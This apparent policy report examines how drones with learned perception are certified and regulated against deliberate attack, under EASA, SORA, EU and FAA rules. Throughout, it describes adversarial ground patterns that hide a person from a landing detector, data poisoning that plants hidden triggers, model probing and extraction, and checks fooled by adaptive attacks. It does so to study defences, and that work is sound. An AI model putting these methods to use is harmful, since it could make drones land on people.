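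Manufacturers can use the same AI tools, and their access to the source code gives them an advantage over most attackers. But they have to repair every aircraft, while an attacker needs only one that still has the flaw. GAO reports no known successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor aircraft. This record is reassuring about past protection, but most of it dates from when finding such flaws took expertise that few people had.

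Periodic reassessment therefore answers the objection well when a manufacturer is still testing its product and can deliver fixes quickly. It fails when the drone's maker has gone out of business, because the operator may have nobody who can repair the software. The operator would then have to disconnect the vulnerable function, ground the drone or fly with a risk that nobody has assessed.

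## Certifying learned functions against deliberate attack

The landing drone's planner must reject every site where the perception model has detected a person within 5 metres. The planner can meet this requirement and still land the drone on a child. If the model misses the child, the planner receives an empty list of people and can accept the site without violating the requirement.

A developer can show under DO-178C that the code running a model does its arithmetic correctly, but the code would do the arithmetic just as correctly with bad weights. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned standard for machine learning, people design conventional software for other people to read and can trace its source code to functional requirements. A training program produces a learned model's detailed design, so nobody can point to the weights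 that implement "detect children". Reviewers therefore need other evidence that the model does what it should.

### Learning assurance

Learning assurance draws its evidence from the data, the training process and the behaviour of the finished model. EASA set out objectives for it in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, and describes them as a usable first set, not definitive guidance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) calls the resulting process W-shaped. EASA adds phases for training and verifying the model to the traditional V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing.

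The developer first defines the operational design domain, the conditions under which the learned function has to work. For the landing detector, these might be heights of 5 to 40 metres, daylight, light rain at most and ground that slopes by less than 10 degrees. EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), one approach EASA suggests is to divide the domain into multidimensional boxes and check the amount of data and the model's stability in each. Splitting six conditions into ten ranges each gives a million boxes, so 100 images per box would require 100 million images. With ten conditions, there would be 10 billion boxes.

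An attacker can satisfy every condition in the list with a printed pattern on a dry lawn at noon, seen from 30 metres, because the list covers height, light and weather but not every possible arrangement of colours on the ground. The developer could exclude adversarial patterns from the domain, but the drone would then need a way to recognise them before deciding whether to trust its detector.

The data must represent the domain and be correctly labeled, and the developer must keep the test images separate from the training images. EASA distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as a lack of photographs of people under parasols, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness, such as sensor noise, and collecting more images cannot eliminate it. Neither category covers deliberate falsification of the data. If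 an attacker poisons 900 of 100,000 images and spreads them evenly across the boxes, the dataset will look as complete as before.

During training, the developer has to avoid both a model too simple for the task and one that memorises its examples. Generalisation is the ability to perform well on new inputs, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the error on the developer's sample and the error in operation. For a finished model tested on n fresh, independent images, a standard bound is

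true average error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 100,000 images and δ at 5%, the last term is 0.0039. A detector that misses 1% of people in the test therefore misses at most about 1.4% on average, with 95% confidence.

EASA lets applicants use such figures to estimate how often the model will fail, with a margin for the generalisation gap. It acknowledges that linking machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and that these errors are averages. A detector with an average error of 1.4% could still fail every time one particular pattern appears.

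Processing after the detector can lower the failure rate. Suppose the detector misses a person in 1% of frames, and the planner rejects a site if the detector finds a person in any of three frames. If the errors were independent, a person would go unnoticed once in a million cases. EASA asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated. For security, that check has to include attacks, since a pattern that stays on the lawn can make the detector miss a person in all three frames.

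A model is robust if its output stays stable when its input changes slightly, for instance because of blur or a dirty lens. EASA's guidance also refers to adversarial cases in this part of the verification. Engineers then convert the model for the mission computer and measure its performance again so they can catch any errors introduced by compression.

Once the drone is in service, EASA expects the applicant to record data that would reveal falling performance or a change in operating conditions, and to define thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. If the detector normally rejects 12% of landing sites, the operator would expect about 120 rejections in 1,000 sites, with a standard deviation of about 10. An alarm triggered by a count below 90 or above 150 would therefore expose a detector that had become much worse. But an attack that hides one child from the detector changes the count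 by only one, so to find it the operator has to keep the images and investigate each near miss.

### A million trials without a failure

Suppose the detector finds the person in each of a million independent trials. If its true probability of missing a person is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 3 in a million, so that is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. A detector with a higher miss rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The developer would need about 3 billion trials without a miss to support a claim of one miss in a billion in the same way.

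The upper bound depends heavily on whether the trials are independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces a million frames in just over nine hours. If the scene changes enough to count as a new trial only every 10 seconds, those frames amount to about 3,300 trials, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1 in 1,100.

Even a million test trials without a miss bound the miss rate only if each kind of scene occurs as often in service as it did in the test. An attacker can place a rare trigger wherever the drone is about to land, so the bound doesn't apply to a drone under attack.

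Testers can search for bad inputs as an attacker would, using the model's weights to design patterns. Finding one shows that the model is vulnerable. If they find none, they can't calculate a similar upper bound, because their attempts are not a random sample of future attacks. The most useful record of such a test states which methods the testers used, how much they knew about the model and how long they worked.

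### EASA's security objectives

Issue 02 contains three objectives for security risks specific to machine learning. They add to AMC 20-42, whose general risk assessment still applies. Under IS-01, the applicant identifies the risks to the system and its datasets that could affect safety. IS-02 requires a documented approach to reducing them. Under IS-03, the applicant validates and verifies that the security controls reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

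For IS-01, EASA suggests considering evasion, poisoning and what it calls "oracle" attacks. In an oracle attack, the attacker feeds a model carefully chosen inputs and observes its outputs. The table applies all three types of attack to the landing detector. Its controls and tests are examples, not EASA requirements.

| Threat (IS-01) | Attack on the landing detector | Possible control (IS-02) | Possible test (IS-03) |
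|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A pattern on the lawn hides a person | Adversarial training and a laser scanner | Testers who know both controls design new patterns |
| Poisoning | Altered photographs teach the model a hidden trigger | Signed data records and a search for triggers | One team poisons a copy of the dataset and another tries to find the changes |
| Model probing | An attacker runs images through the computer of a stolen drone | Encrypted weights and no confidence scores in the output | Testers try to copy the model from its answers |

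Probing causes no accident by itself, but EASA warns that what an attacker learns from it can help them prepare evasion, poisoning or extraction of the model. The number of queries an attacker can make depends heavily on their access. Someone with a stolen computer that processes 20 images a second could make about 1.7 million queries a day, while a customer who can only order parcels and watch whether the drone accepts the garden gets one answer per delivery.

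EASA gives STRIP, the technique that blends images to expose triggers, as an example of a check against poisoning before a model enters service. STRIP needs an image that contains the trigger. The developer may have some in a poisoned dataset, but if the backdoor came with downloaded weights, only someone else may have the images that created it. A clean result from STRIP would then be little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

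EASA admits that researchers are still studying the security of machine learning and that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. It expects a learned function's initial protection to degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. Designers should therefore make these systems resilient and able to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

This admission means that compliance with IS-03 can show only that a control works against the attacks the applicant identified and tried. The umbrella experiments on PercepGuard showed that a check can often catch ordinary attacks yet miss nearly all attacks redesigned to evade it. Tests are therefore much stronger evidence when the attackers know the defence. The drone also needs a safe response that doesn't depend on recognising the attack, such as a separate monitor that rejects sites with objects above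 a certain height.

### What the ACAS Xu proofs cover

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region, including any that an attacker chooses. The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained neural networks to replace its very large table of decisions. Each early network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

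*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes Reluplex as the first solver of its type designed specifically for deep neural networks, and reports its use to check ten avoidance properties on early ACAS Xu networks. The solver searches a chosen region of inputs for one that breaks the property. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region.

A tiny network shows how this works. Let

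y = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3)

and suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 for any x from 0 to 2. In this range x − 3 is always negative, so the second term is zero. If x is at most 1, the first term is also zero and y is 0. If x is between 1 and 2, y equals x − 1, which is at most 1. Two cases settle the matter for infinitely many inputs.

Each early ACAS Xu network has 300 "max" units, and each unit can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a unit into two cases only when it has to. Checking larger networks can still take more computing time than is available.

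One of the ACAS Xu properties requires that "clear of conflict" not be the network's preferred instruction when another aircraft is between about 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone at high speed. A proof of this property rules out any hidden trigger within those distances, angles and speeds that would make the network prefer "clear of conflict", whereas testing even a million points in that range could miss one.

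The proof takes the five numbers as given. If a false radio message reports a nonexistent aircraft 1,600 feet ahead, the network may order an unnecessary turn, even though that is the correct response to its inputs. The proof applies only to the weights that the solver examined, so engineers have to repeat or extend it if they retrain or compress the network. It also covers only the property as written, which might rule out one wrong instruction but permit another that is almost as bad.

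Camera images are much harder to handle. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers instead of five. A faster computer would help, but nobody can specify the set of all images that contain a child, so engineers can't state the property they would most like to prove.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness avoids defining "child" by starting from a particular image. It proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for that image. In the simplified detector from the discussion of evasion attacks, each of 10,000 pixels had a weight of 0.0005 or −0.0005. If every pixel may change by up to ε, the score can fall by at most

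10,000 × 0.0005 × ε = 5ε

A person with a score of 0.5 stays above the detection threshold of 0.3 under every possible change of size ε below 0.04, including changes that no tester has thought of. For a deep network, a program can calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could take and carry these limits through the layers. The limits usually widen from layer to layer, so the program may fail to certify a safe image.

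A certificate that covers changes of up to 0.04 per pixel does not cover a printed sheet, which can turn a green pixel red. Other certificates cover patches of limited size. Suppose a model examines a landing image 200 pixels wide through 200 overlapping vertical strips, each 20 pixels wide and wrapping round at the edge. Each strip votes "occupied" or "clear", and the majority decides. A patch 30 pixels wide touches 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 strips. If the vote is 150 to 50 for "occupied", an attacker who controls all 49 can reduce it only to 101 to 99, so the model still answers "occupied".

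The guarantee depends on the drone's height. With the camera used in earlier examples, a sheet 1.2 metres wide is 30 pixels wide in the image from 40 metres up and 40 pixels wide from 30 metres. At 40 pixels, the sheet touches 59 strips, enough to reverse the same vote. A narrow strip also shows little of the scene, so the method can lose accuracy on ordinary images. If each strip takes 5 milliseconds to process, the drone needs a second to examine one image.

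A certificate for a test image may not apply to the next image in flight. The drone has to calculate a new one or rely on the share of test images that received certificates, which is again an average. A certificate also guarantees only that alterations within the stated limit won't change the model's answer. If the model has already missed the child in the unaltered image, the wrong answer, "clear", may be certified. The method still improves on testing against a list of known patterns, provided the stated limit matches what an attacker can physically do.

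### Oversight and the gap for unmanned aircraft

EASA grades AI applications by how much they leave to people. In EASA (2026), a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the agency describes four levels:

| Level | Role of the AI | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without direct contact with the user or a link to decisions | Sorts flight images for later analysis |
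| 1 | Assists a person | Marks possible landing sites for an operator to choose from |
| 2 | Acts automatically under human oversight | Chooses a site while an operator watches and can stop the landing |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Chooses a site and lands by itself |

Most of the drone examples are illustrations, but EASA clearly has drone uses in mind. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists detect-and-avoid and obstacle detection on delivery pads. EASA also names manufacturers of unmanned aircraft and operators among those affected by its planned AI rules.

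Those rules are still being developed. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, is the first step towards regulation, while Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper explores what later regulation might cover. The two documents were published seven months apart.

| | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Purpose | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Guidance that prepares for future rules |
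| AI levels | 1 and 2 | Extends the earlier guidance to level 3 |
| Techniques | Supervised and unsupervised machine learning | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, among others |
| Comments closed | March 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to extend the NPA's framework later to reinforcement learning, generative AI and other techniques. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal. EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Neither the first proposal nor the concept paper is binding.

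A drone that chooses a landing spot and descends without live human intervention belongs to level 3. Its detector may use ordinary supervised learning, which the NPA covers, but the NPA doesn't cover using the detector at this level of autonomy. A manufacturer could claim level 2 by having an operator watch each landing. At one metre a second, a descent from 30 metres gives the operator 30 seconds to look at the video, notice the child and stop the drone. If the same person supervises 20 aircraft and a regional cell outage makes several land at once, they can provide little real oversight.

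*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes two forms of oversight for level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, while in delegated oversight, an independent technical system monitors it. If the blog's account is accurate, remote oversight is a weak defence against evasion, because an attack that hides the child can also prevent the alert. Delegated oversight could work better, but only if the second system uses sensors or methods that the same pattern can't defeat.

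The post also describes a "net safety benefit", under which an AI function that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable for accidents, since a detector that prevents 50 injuries a year and causes one is better than no detector. But a security assessment shouldn't give the same credit, because past accident figures are weak evidence of how the function would perform under attack.

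### Articles 15 and 108 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) traces three risks to Article 15(5): adversarial inputs, model poisoning and the exploitation of model flaws. These risks are similar to the threats in EASA's IS-01.

Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules under it take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. A drone maker will therefore meet Article 15 mainly through aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Article 15.

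Unmanned Airspace and AVweb both report that the NPA covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and neither mentions attacks. Both are short news items, so the omission doesn't show that the proposal neglects security. To address attacks, the final rules would have to require applicants to demonstrate resistance to deliberate manipulation, not only good performance under natural variation.

A draft European standard, prEN 18282, suggests what such a demonstration might involve. CEN and CENELEC drafted it to support Article 15(5) and released it for formal comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoning and evasion. One section on adversarial testing covers what testers should assume about an attacker's knowledge, and another covers the criteria for passing. The draft does not guarantee protection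 against all attacks, and it lets a provider justify alternatives where a technique is not reasonably attainable. It applies to high-risk AI systems in general, so aviation authorities would still have to decide how much protection a landing drone needs.

### ED-324/ARP6983 and the missing security report

Industry began work on its own standard in 2019, when EUROCAE and SAE International formed a joint committee. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing aerospace standards suited machine learning and outlined what a new one would need. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing guidelines with the committee's draft list of learning assurance objectives. Only three of the guidelines covered more than half of the list. Measuring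 them against the committee's list favours the committee's own approach, but the comparison still shows how little the available guidelines agreed.

The resulting standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will cover both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The August 2025 draft limited the first issue to supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service, and to functions at design assurance level C or below. It left out information security. SAE International and EUROCAE were then working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026.

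By 27 October 2026 the target was 31 December, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft. The same page gives dates for two related reports:

| Document | Target in August 2025 | Target in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | June 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Assessment of information security concerns | No date given | 31 December 2026 |
| Reinforcement learning and gaps in ED-324 | No date given | 30 June 2027 |

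The limit to level C seriously restricts the landing drone. If a missed person could lead to a death that the applicant classes as catastrophic, the function needs level A, and the draft can't be used for the detector on its own. The applicant would have to give the critical task to something else, such as a conventionally developed monitor. This restriction helps security because it discourages designs in which deceiving one model could get someone killed.

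The draft largely treats machine learning safety as meeting performance thresholds and accepted error rates. An applicant could meet those thresholds with a detector that fails on a hidden trigger. To address the trigger, the applicant would have to rely on the planned security report or EASA's IS objectives. The report will assess security concerns, so even if it appears on time, it may not contain requirements that an applicant can follow.

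In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned functions, which stay fixed after training, from learning functions, which keep changing in service. It favours gradual introduction and the use of industry standards. That approach fits the first issue of ARP6983 well, but it makes American progress depend partly on the committee's schedule. The roadmap gives general direction, whereas EASA's Issue 02 gives applicants numbered objectives, including three on security.

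Manufacturers can seek approval before the final rules are issued, because EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. A drone maker could agree with the agency on IS-01 to IS-03 and on additional conditions for unsupervised landing. The agreement would bind only that project, so another manufacturer with the same detector might negotiate different tests.

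## Which approval route applies to which drone

EASA can attach special conditions on learned functions only to drones that go through a certification project, and most do not. European and American regulators demand more for riskier flights, so two aircraft with identical planners can face very different scrutiny.

### Open, specific and certified operations

EU Regulation 2019/947 divides civil drone operations into three categories:

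| Category | Typical operation | Demands on onboard software | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | A drone under 25 kg that stays in the pilot's sight, flies below 120 metres and drops nothing | Functions set by the drone's class, such as a height limit or, in class C2, a protected command link | Mainly the manufacturer |
| Specific | Parcel delivery beyond the pilot's sight | Depends on a risk assessment of the operation | The manufacturer, the national authority or EASA, depending on the risk |
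| Certified | Carrying people | Assurance like that for crewed aircraft, including standards such as DO-178C and AMC 20-42 | EASA |

The delivery drone doesn't qualify for the open category, because it flies out of sight and drops parcels. The two DJI models that Xie and colleagues lured towards a patterned umbrella do qualify, because they weigh less than 250 grams. The rules for that class limit speed and height but don't cover whether a pattern can deceive the tracker.

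### SORA for the delivery drone

Most delivery flights belong in the specific category, where the operator needs an authorisation from the national authority. Operators usually justify an authorisation with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) adopts version 2.5, which has ten steps. SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, in mostly uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours.

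Suppose a drone 2 metres across flies at up to 30 metres a second over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. In step 1 of SORA, the operator describes the flights. In step 2, the operator uses a table to convert size, speed and population density into a ground risk class, here 6 on a scale of 1 to 10. In step 3, the operator can lower the class by one point by showing that most people under the route are indoors, and by another by fitting a parachute of medium robustness, which leaves 4.

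Steps 4 and 5 deal with crewed aircraft. Low flight over a town in uncontrolled airspace starts in air risk class c, on a scale from a to d. The operator might lower this to b by showing that few crewed aircraft use the area. Step 6 sets how well the drone must detect and avoid those that do.

Step 7 combines the ground and air classes into a specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL, from I to VI. A higher SAIL means that the operation may lose control less often: about once in 1,000 flight hours at SAIL III, 10,000 at SAIL IV and 100,000 at SAIL V. With the air risk at class b, the result depends on the reductions claimed in step 3:

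| Reductions claimed | Final ground risk class | SAIL | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | Type certificate from EASA |
| People indoors | 5 | IV | Design verification report from EASA |
| People indoors and a parachute | 4 | III | The national authority may accept the designer's own statement |

The planner is the same in all three rows. Adding a parachute replaces EASA's examination of the design with a statement from the company that made it. That is reasonable for a motor failure, since the parachute softens the impact. But a planner with a hidden trigger can land the drone under full power on a child in a garden, where the parachute never opens and the child has no shelter. Neither the parachute nor the assumption that people are indoors makes that attack less harmful, but together they remove most of the outside scrutiny that might have found the trigger.

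Step 8 covers containment, which keeps the drone from flying into neighbouring areas. If the operator claims high robustness for the containment or the parachute, the authority should require an EASA report on that part even at a low SAIL. Step 9 lists 17 safety objectives, and in step 10 the operator compiles the evidence.

Each objective's robustness level is the lower of two grades, one for how much the measure reduces the risk and one for how good the evidence for it is. For the lowest evidence grade, the applicant only has to declare that the measure works. The objective on system safety and reliability requires low robustness at SAIL III, medium at SAIL IV and high above that. It requires a recognised software development process only at the high level. The delivery drone can therefore fly at SAIL III without anyone outside the company having read its planner's code.

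### Whether SORA considers an attacker

SORA excludes security, privacy and insurance from its scope. EASA adds that national authorities may consider other harms when appropriate, and gives cybersecurity as an example. Regulation 2019/947 separately requires operators in the specific category to have measures against unlawful interference and unauthorised access, but none of SORA's ten steps includes the attack-path analysis that applicants do under AMC 20-42. National authorities might therefore differ on whether to require that analysis for the same drone.

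SORA covers the effects of an attack but not its malicious cause. It treats an operation as out of control when no contingency procedure can handle the situation, whether because of a malicious update or a broken motor. The omission matters because SORA's permitted loss-of-control rate suits faults that occur separately. If 300 drones each fly two hours a day, a rate of one loss of control per 1,000 hours allows 0.6 a day across the fleet. An altered file could bring down all 300 in one morning, as many losses as that rate allows in 500 days.

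For drones that fly in relation to one another, as in a light show, SORA recommends examining common-mode failures, in which one cause affects several aircraft. Delivery drones fly separately but run the same software, so an operator would do well to make the same check.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the radio rules

Product law covers part of what SORA leaves out. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of connected products to assess cybersecurity risks, list software components, fix flaws and supply security updates. It applies in full from 11 December 2027, but since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission expects the Act to cover "a large majority of drones", according to its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026).

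Article 2 of the Act exempts products certified under the EU's basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139, and products made exclusively for defence:

| Drone | Does the Act apply? | Security check under aviation rules |
|---|---|---|
| Camera drone in the open category | Yes | Limited to the functions its class requires |
| Delivery drone at SAIL III | Yes, if someone places it on the market | Whatever the national authority asks for |
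| Delivery drone at SAIL IV | Probably, because a design verification report is not a certificate | EASA checks SORA's design requirements, which exclude security |
| Drone with an EASA type certificate | No | A security assessment such as AMC 20-42 |
| Drone made only for armed forces | No | Military rules |

Since August 2025, a supplementary regulation under the Radio Equipment Directive has required internet-connected radio equipment to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and guard against fraud. Equipment covered by the basic aviation regulation is exempt from the data and fraud requirements, but not from the one on networks. Drones with a certified design that use only protected aeronautical frequencies fall outside the directive. A buyer can learn little about the planner from compliance with these rules, because a drone that does not harm the network can still land in the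 wrong place.

Some drones are probably covered by neither product law nor certification. The Act covers products that a company supplies to the market. A delivery company that builds aircraft in the EU for its own fleet may never supply them to anyone, and at SAIL III the aircraft don't need a certificate either. Whether the Act applies could depend on whether one subsidiary sells the drones to another. Most of the Act also doesn't apply to models already on the market before December 2027, unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially. A fleet bought in 2026 could still be flying in 2032 under an authorisation granted without any check of its security.

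Even where the Act applies, most drone makers can assess their own compliance, because drones are not on its lists of important and critical products, which can require outside assessment. But unlike SORA, the Act makes the manufacturer legally responsible for updates.

### What the Commission plans to add

The European Commission's plan of 11 February 2026 is mainly about people who misuse drones. In it, the Commission promises a Drone Security Package that would extend registration and identification to all drones above 100 grams. Registration helps the police find an operator, but it doesn't prevent or reveal tampering with the planner.

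Two other proposals in the plan are more relevant to onboard software. The Commission wants a Union-wide assessment of risks in the supply chain for drones' digital components, and an apparently voluntary "Trusted Drone Label" verified by an independent third party. The label could mean that an outside examiner checks software that now needs only a declaration. Its value will depend on the criteria, which the plan doesn't specify, and on whether examiners recheck the software after each update. Under the plan, some operations would also no longer need prior approval, which would reduce scrutiny by authorities.

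The EU's general regulation on reporting aviation incidents, 376/2014, leaves another gap. For drones that need neither a certificate nor a declaration, the regulation requires a report only if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if a crewed aircraft is involved. If a false landing-site list sent such a drone to an empty field, the incident could go unreported, even though it would warn the operator of the problem without anyone being hurt.

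### Type certification and Part 108 in the United States

Type certification, the FAA's approval of a design, is slow when no established criteria exist. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a hearing at which makers of air taxis and related components complained about unclear standards and an opaque process. For small drones, the FAA has written criteria that rely heavily on flight testing. Its criteria for the Matternet M2, a delivery drone it certified in 2022, require the applicant to test all software that could affect safety, track every change to it, and protect the aircraft from intentional unauthorised electronic interaction.

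Many delivery companies have used exemptions instead of type certificates. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with certificates under Part 135, the rules for small air carriers. That certificate approves only the operator, so the aircraft still needs separate approval.

Part 108 would create a standard route for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA proposed it on 7 August 2025. A final version has been under White House review since 10 July 2026, and the legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final text is not public. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, the transport department's chief of staff, said it would closely match what is already public, so the proposal is a reasonable guide.

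Under the proposal, drones would not need an airworthiness certificate. Instead, the manufacturer would submit a declaration that the aircraft meets accepted standards, and FlightGlobal reports that the FAA would have to approve it. According to eCFR's *Declaration of compliance*, makers of certain small drones that fly over people already submit similar declarations for the FAA to accept. In deciding whether to approve a declaration, the FAA would start from the manufacturer's account of the design instead of investigating the design itself.

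Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) sets out the cybersecurity duties:

| Who | Proposed duty | What they would report to the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Protect equipment, systems and networks from intentional unauthorised electronic interaction | Any identified hazard, within 10 days |
| Operator | Keep a cybersecurity policy, limit employees' access and review the policy every year | Loss of control or unauthorised access, within 96 hours |
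| Traffic-management service | Keep a similar policy and measure how well it works | Unauthorised access or an unplanned outage |

The FAA expects to accept a security standard for manufacturers rather than prescribe one. The standard would have requirements like those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describes how an organisation should manage security. A company could follow that framework well and still have a flaw in the program that reads mission files, so whether anyone tests the aircraft's own software by attacking it before approval will largely depend on which standard is chosen.

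The reporting rule for operators covers unauthorised access to a network even if no flight is affected. A false update like the one in the QBase incident would probably qualify. A printed pattern that makes a drone land on the wrong lawn might not, since nobody has entered a network and the crew may never have lost control. The 96-hour deadline runs from the incident, not from its discovery. If an intruder has access to the planning server for a month before anyone notices, the report is already more than three weeks late. For manufacturers, Crowell & Moring points out that the proposal doesn't define "hazard", but thinks the FAA could reasonably include cybersecurity incidents.

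The approval route for software changes is less clear. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that manufacturers would have to keep compliance and software records. These would help an investigator work out which version a drone was running, but they would not stop a bad update. Crowell & Moring describes no separate FAA review for each new version. If the final rule lets manufacturers decide when a change needs a new declaration, a compromised update could reach the fleet without anyone at the FAA seeing it.

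In a separate proposal, the Federal Communications Commission is considering whether drone makers should disclose detailed information about their hardware and software (McNabb, 2026, *FCC Proposal Could Bring Drone Software and Supply Chains Under Greater Scrutiny*). Disclosure could make more of this software visible, but it would have the same limits as a software bill of materials.

### Military airworthiness

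Armed forces usually approve their own aircraft, because civil aviation law exempts them. NATO's STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for fixed-wing drones between 150 and 20,000 kilograms, and STANAG 4703 covers lighter ones. The US forces use MIL-HDBK-516C, a catalogue of criteria for structures, engines, computers and software. Each programme selects the criteria that apply to its aircraft.

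The UK's Military Aviation Authority also sorts drones into open, specific and certified categories, but it assigns responsibility differently from civil regulators. If an aircraft poses a significant risk to life, a senior officer called the duty holder is personally accountable for that risk and must keep it tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder can restrict a drone to an empty range or accept the loss of a cheap aircraft, whereas a civil applicant would have to show that the aircraft meets a fixed safety target. The authority also has a regulation on cybersecurity for airworthiness.

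Military users have more reason to expect attackers, but an airworthiness assessment mainly covers danger to crews and people below. If someone paints a decoy on a field and a reconnaissance drone photographs it instead of a real tank, the mission fails even though the drone has flown safely. The attack may not count as an airworthiness problem, so the people who test mission performance have to look for it.

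Armed drones are also subject to weapons reviews. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but conducts its own legal reviews. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive calls for realistic testing, cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause. Later software changes require new tests to show that safety features still work.

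The weapon review is stricter than anything a delivery drone faces at SAIL III. It applies to drones that choose targets, so an unarmed military cargo drone with the same navigation and landing software would not need it.

### How much assurance a small drone should need

Drone companies have a strong case against full aviation assurance. A security and software programme costing, for illustration, €2 million would add €40,000 to the cost of each aircraft in a run of 50. Many small manufacturers would give up, and their customers would keep sending technicians up towers or vans through traffic, which also carries risks. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the industry's trade association, AUVSI, argues that case-by-case waivers have limited growth and slowed innovation. Authorities have limited capacity too. The European Commission reports that operational authorisations in the EU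 rose from about 700 to over 3,400 in a year, and a regulator that had to review the code behind each one would soon have a long backlog.

Heavy assurance can also make a drone less secure by delaying fixes, as with level A code. Rules that ignore differences in risk waste scarce expertise, since a company that plans flights over cornfields needs less protection than one that directs traffic over Dallas. Beard (2025), in *Aviation manufacturing group advocates for risk-based cyber approaches*, quotes a manufacturers' association that wants the proposed US requirements for service providers to vary with the operations they support.

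The case against relying on declarations is that an honest manufacturer can sign a false one. If a company doesn't know that an intruder has access to its build server, its engineers will truthfully report that they followed every procedure. Accident statistics may not expose the problem either, because the fleet may fly normally until the attacker acts. An outside tester who rebuilds the software or tries to break into the update server might find what the company missed.

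The cost argument also weakens as a fleet grows. Spread over 20,000 drones, the same €2 million adds only €100 to each, while a single malicious file can reach all of them. The proposed Part 108 takes some account of scale. Operators of limited, lower-risk flights would need a permit, while those with larger or more complex operations would need a certificate, which the FAA examines more thoroughly. But that distinction applies to the operator, so a manufacturer that supplies 200 small operators could have its software on the largest fleet of all without any customer big enough to need a certificate.

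Regulators could keep declarations for small fleets and require an outside examination of the update system once, say, 1,000 aircraft accept files signed with the same key. The examiner would visit one company instead of 200, and the manufacturer could still release urgent fixes without waiting for approval of each one. Below the threshold, regulators could require every update to fly first on a handful of drones. This would cost little and would catch an attack that takes effect at once, but not one delayed by a month.
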